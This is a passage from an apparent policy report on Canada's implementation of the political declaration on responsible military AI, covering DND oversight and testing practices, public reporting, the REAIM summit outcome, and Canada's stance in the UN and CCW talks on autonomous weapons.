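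The match is weaker on senior oversight. To encourage innovation, the strategy places decisions about AI at "the lowest appropriate level", while under measure C, senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. The two are compatible if someone decides which applications are high-consequence. A junior manager could safely approve one of the strategy's examples, a prototype chatbot that answers questions about military dress rules, but should not be able to approve an image-recognition tool for selecting targets. The strategy contains no threshold that separates the two cases.

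Testing presents a similar difficulty. DND wants to balance testing and risk reduction against the "agility" needed to adopt AI quickly. Any armed force faces this trade-off, and the declaration doesn't settle it either. But without a standard or a named decision-maker, a project team under pressure could treat a short trial as sufficient.

The strategy doesn't require that systems can be switched off, but this is probably a drafting gap rather than a disagreement with the principle. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the Government of Canada included "governability" among the qualities that military AI needs. NATO uses that word partly to mean the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system, which is nearly the same as measure J.

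### What Canada has told the public

The declaration commits states to make their endorsement public, which Canada has done, and to release appropriate information on implementation. The second commitment is harder to judge because Canada's main statements on military AI don't refer to the declaration. In his Seoul speech, for example, Blair cited the 2023 Call to Action and the summit's new Blueprint for Action, which Canada endorsed, but not the declaration. This was a natural choice, since both texts came from the series of summits he was addressing.

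Canada's 2025 UN submission also does not mention the declaration, which is more surprising because the submission set out Canada's views on military AI. It called for a "global baseline of responsible governance", listed lawfulness, accountability, transparency, reliability, governability and equity as necessary throughout a system's life, and described human control and oversight as central. The declaration would have been an obvious example, since Canada had agreed to co-lead its accountability group.

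Other official references may exist, and the commitment doesn't oblige a government to use the declaration's name, so information about testing or training would count under any title. By that standard, Canada has released some information in a strategy, an annual results report and an article about the AI Centre. These documents contain a fair amount about plans and activity. For instance, the results report records that the Centre had filled its posts within its budget. They contain much less about whether a particular measure is in effect. DND could keep the commitment more convincingly by publishing a short account of its rules under each measure, which it could do without revealing how any weapon works.

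### What an outsider can check

Gradient Ascent, a digital programme run by Canada's special operations command, illustrates how much detail is public. According to the Department of National Defence results report, in 2024-25 the programme delivered "AI-enabled microservices", small pieces of software that each do one job, and dashboards that support decisions "at all levels". It also gave reusable code and digital tools to the navy, army and air force.

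An outsider can learn from the report who runs the programme, roughly what it makes and who receives the results. The dashboards sound like decision support systems, which the declaration covers, but the report doesn't describe the decisions they support. Its description would fit both a dashboard that tracks vehicle repairs and one that ranks possible targets, which would need very different levels of care.

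The report also leaves out error rates, user training and the records that auditors could examine, so a reader can't check measures E to G. Sharing code also raises a question about measures H and I, because a tool that works for a special forces headquarters may perform badly on a ship, where the data and decisions are different. The declaration calls for testing within a system's defined uses, so the navy should test the tool again before relying on it. It may well do so, but the report doesn't include this information.

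Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew a targeting tool's error rates could exploit them. Secrecy is harder to justify for routine software, and DND has been more open about that in the past. The AI strategy describes a project that used three years of sensor data from selected navy ships to predict mechanical failures. The algorithms could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time. They also raised false alarms, but the strategy doesn't give the rate, so readers can't tell how much unnecessary work the system would cause. These details still let an informed outsider ask sensible questions. DND could provide similar details for current projects by publishing an edited version of the AI Project Inventory.

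### Did the declaration cause any of this?

Canada's strategy came soon after it endorsed the declaration and contains many of the same ideas. Most of those ideas were already in Canadian or allied policy, so the strategy may not have drawn them from the declaration.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Canada is a NATO member, and its 2025 list of principles for the UN closely resembles NATO's. The federal directive on automated decisions has applied to new systems since April 2020, and the duty to review weapons is decades older. The strategy's ethics chapter cites NATO's principles and the federal directive but not the declaration, which suggests that the declaration may not have been one of its sources.

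Features peculiar to the declaration would be better evidence of its influence than shared ideas about law or reliability. One is the phrase "appropriate care", which doesn't appear in the strategy. The term "automation bias" is more promising evidence. The strategy warns only against "inappropriate reliance" on automated systems, but Canada's 2025 UN submission used the term. Canada had taken on measure G by then, so the working group may have influenced the wording. This is still weak evidence, because researchers had been using the term for decades.

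Canada may instead have endorsed the declaration because it already planned to adopt these practices, so endorsement would require little more of it. The finished strategy is consistent with either explanation, but drafts of the strategy or the ethics framework from before and after November 2023 would help to distinguish them.

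## What did Canada do after the US-led process stopped?

Canada kept supporting voluntary standards for military AI after the US-led process stopped in 2025, but it did not join other states in calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. It co-sponsored a UN resolution that the United States voted against and endorsed the outcome document of the 2026 REAIM summit, which the United States refused to sign. No country appears to have taken over the work of the Accountability Working Group.

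### A halted process, not a withdrawn endorsement

The clearest account of the halt is a single passage in Just Security's February 2026 article *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, which mentions the declaration's plenary and working groups and then reports that "the process stopped" with the change of US administration in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* offers some support, as it refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM summits absorb some of it. Neither article cites an official announcement. Just Security mentions only one plenary, so the second, planned for 2025, probably never took place.

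Nobody is convening the endorsing states, but a non-exhaustive search found no withdrawal by the United States or any other state, which would have meant renouncing the measures themselves. Canada's promises don't depend on American meetings. It agreed to continue discussions with the other endorsing states, and any of them could presumably host a meeting.

### The American change of course

US policy moved away from the declaration. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported an earlier version the year before. In its explanation of vote, quoted by Just Security, it warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards centralised global control over the technology and American forces. The resolution was modest, and its main practical step was to convene three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. According to Bruun, Palayer and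 Boulanin, the General Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and permits "any lawful use" of military AI. CIGI reports that it also orders officials to remove bureaucratic barriers and sets out future uses of AI agents, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps of carrying out an attack).

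Under the declaration, militaries should train personnel, keep auditable records and test their systems even where no law clearly requires it. American forces may still do all of this, so the strategy isn't a formal break with the declaration. But officials in other countries who want to spend money on these practices can no longer count on the US government to argue for them.

### Canada at the UN and in A Coruña

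Canada and the United States took opposite sides on the UN resolution. Global Affairs Canada told the disarmament committee in October 2025 that Canada was "fully supportive" of it, and thanked the sponsors for keeping the likely costs down. The main co-sponsors included Canada, Portugal and Austria, the leaders of two of the declaration's three working groups. The United States, co-leader of the third, opposed the resolution.

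Canada endorsed the outcome document of the REAIM summit held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending initially did so, and the United States and China were not among them, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Particle News, a news aggregator and so a weak source, names Canada among the first 35. A later list, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes Canada among 45 endorsers. About 60 governments backed each of the two earlier summit documents.

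Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told the agency that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, better relations with Washington would not persuade all of them to return. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

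*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), a document of 28 numbered paragraphs, is more concrete than the declaration in several places, but its wording is looser. The declaration describes what states "should" do, while the Pathways "invite" governments, companies, universities and civil society to act, and several recommendations begin with "encourage" or "consider".

| Subject | Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
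|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" | States and individuals, not machines, are accountable for actions and omissions |
| Decision support | Covered only by the general measures | Should support human judgment, not replace it |
| Records | Defence personnel can audit methods, data and documentation | Audit trails and incident reporting throughout a system's life |
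| Investigations | Nothing specific | Digital forensics and after-action reviews |
| Training | Should reduce automation bias | Familiarisation phase before operational use; no mention of automation bias |
| Oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
| Failure | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system | No requirement to be able to switch a system off |
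| Information | Release appropriate information to the public | Share national policies voluntarily, where security allows |

The Pathways add most on accountability. An incident report, an audit trail and a set review procedure would help investigators find out why software mistook a farm lorry for a military truck. The Pathways also call on states to avoid "accountability gaps", although West had argued that none exist. They don't specify how long to keep records or who may see them, which leaves much of the practical work that faced Canada and Portugal still to be done.

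Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. The 2024 Blueprint for Action did, and according to Just Security, China did not support it mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. China did not support the Pathways either, even though they don't mention nuclear weapons.

The Pathways cover much of the same ground as measures E to G, but they do not mention the declaration or its working groups, even in a paragraph listing related work at the UN. A non-exhaustive search found no government that has publicly taken up the accountability group's work, though several commentators wanted one to. Horowitz and Kahn urged middle powers to continue the summits whether or not the great powers took part. In CIGI's commentary, Kyle Volpi Hiebert called on the countries that signed the Pathways to develop an accountability framework for autonomous weapons and preserve it until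 the military powers see its value. Canada was better placed than most to try this because it had co-led the accountability group with Portugal, and both countries had endorsed the Pathways.

### From a promised ban to "where it is required"

Canada once had a much bolder policy on autonomous weapons. In a December 2019 mandate letter, the prime minister told his foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to support efforts to ban them. Project Ploughshares' *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020) welcomed this as a new priority. But just before the first REAIM summit in February 2023, Branka Marijan wrote in Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* that the government had never implemented the mandate and that she could not tell whether it still applied.

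In March 2022, Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices, which Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* interpreted as voluntary. These six countries were more cautious than a group of 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that wanted limits on certain weapons.

A ban would also have forced Canada to define how much human control it considered necessary. The defence policy of the time promised "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force, and Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* asked the government to clarify the phrase. The 2024 AI strategy replaced it with a "human in the loop", which sounds stricter but is also undefined.

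Since 2024, talks in the CCW have centred on a "rolling text", which the chair updates as states discuss it. This draft contains possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, including prohibitions, restrictions and accountability. Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin list Portugal and Austria among them, but not Canada. The statement left open whether the result should be legally binding, so Canada could have joined without committing to a treaty.

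Two months later, Canada explained its position in writing because the annual CCW meeting had no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. In its working paper, Canada (2025) praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and stressed that humanitarian law binds states whatever technology they use. It called for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold distinction, proportionality and precaution. The paper took no position on starting negotiations.

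The words "where it is required" could mean that every attack needs meaningful human control, since the three principles apply to every attack. They could also mean that only some attacks need it, so a radar-hunting drone over an empty sea might be acceptable without further human decision. The second reading is close to the American view that the human role depends on context. It is harder to reconcile with the Canadian military's own human-in-the-loop rule for lethal applications, which is, at least on paper, firmer than the position Canada takes abroad.

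Canada's UN record shows similar caution. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution urging CCW members to complete the rolling text "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States voted against after voting in favour the previous year. Canada neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin do not list Canada among its main co-sponsors, although they do list it among those of the resolution on military AI.

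Support for negotiations then grew quickly. It passed 70 states during the expert group's March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the supporters. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

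Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the November conference with a proposal to launch negotiations. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A non-exhaustive search found no Canadian statement from the conference. The CCW works by consensus, so Canada evidently did not block the outcome. This reveals little about what Canada wanted, since the United States and Russia did not block it either.

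### Has Canada been on the sidelines?

Marijan also told the House of Commons defence committee that Canada hadn't "really contributed much" to the UN talks, though she thought it could become a leader in the REAIM discussions (testimony on openparliament.ca).

Canada's co-lead role is only weak evidence against a sweeping version of this criticism, because it was in a different forum and the group published no guidance that would show what Canada contributed. Canada's proposals in the CCW are stronger evidence. Craig Martin, a law professor who is also critical of Canada's position, describes its papers on algorithmic bias and on regulation based on humanitarian law as substantive contributions. Marijan's description therefore fits Canada's reluctance to take a side better than it fits the amount of work Canada has done.

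Marijan mentioned scarce resources in her testimony, and in her 2023 article she also blamed a lack of clear political direction. The lack of direction is the more convincing explanation of what happened in 2025, because Canada drafted papers and led a working group, which take a good deal of staff time, while adding its name to Brazil's statement would have taken very little.

### The arguments over a treaty

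In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, published in July 2026, Martin urged Canada to end what he calls its "studied ambiguity" and support negotiations on the rolling text and a binding treaty. He considers the text the most developed international framework yet, and argues that it closely matches Canada's stated views on human control and humanitarian law. He also warns that technology is outpacing the talks, since armed forces have arguably already used AI targeting and weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. In his view, Canada's history of humanitarian treaty-making puts it in a good position to lead.

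Martin wrote that many people saw November's conference as the CCW's last chance. The extension to 2028 makes his deadline less urgent but doesn't weaken the rest of his argument. If the rolling text already matches Canadian policy, a treaty based on it should require Canada to give up little. It would change Canada's conduct less than that of states with weaker rules, so the main benefit would depend on which other states joined.

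One reason for caution is interoperability, the ability of Canadian and American forces to fight together. If a treaty barred Canada from using an autonomous weapon, a Canadian officer in a US-led headquarters might have to withdraw from planning strikes that use it. That could slow an operation or make the Americans less willing to give Canadians important posts. Project Ploughshares attributes Canada's ambiguity partly to the positions of its key allies.

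This is a real drawback, but allies don't all share the American position. Seventeen of the 42 states in Brazil's statement belong to NATO, among them France, Germany and Italy. Canada also championed the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States has never joined, and the two countries' forces have continued to operate together. Joint operations would be harder to reconcile with a treaty on autonomous weapons if autonomy spread through shared software as well as individual weapons, so Canada would need to negotiate clear rules for them.

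The CCW works by consensus, so staying within it keeps the main military powers in the talks but lets any one of them block a strong text. States could instead negotiate in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. That could produce stricter rules sooner, but without binding the countries most likely to use the weapons. Even a weak agreement would have some value for Canada if it included the United States, its closest military partner. Such an agreement looks unlikely after the United States voted against three days of informal talks.

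The remaining argument for caution is that existing law may be enough. Several states in the CCW hold this view and would rather clarify how the law applies than write new rules. Canada has not taken that position outright, though in 2024 it found it unclear what gaps a treaty would fill. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely and that UN negotiations may not reflect what militaries are actually doing. Martin replies that the Red Cross and a growing number of scholars doubt that weapons with little or no human supervision can comply with the law in all circumstances. The argument for relying on existing law is also weakened by states' continuing disagreement about whether that law requires human control at all, since clarifying it would mean settling much of the same dispute.

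Canada could act without waiting for Washington or for consensus in Geneva. Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, published a proposal that Prime Minister Mark Carney rule out AI-assisted weapons that can select and attack people without a human decision, and then promote that position in NATO and at the UN. The same article called for a public directive on military AI covering testing, controls on attacks and accountability. The pledge would allow a drone that attacks an unmanned radar, but not one that hunts a radar crew. It would also clarify what "human in the loop" means for attacks on people.
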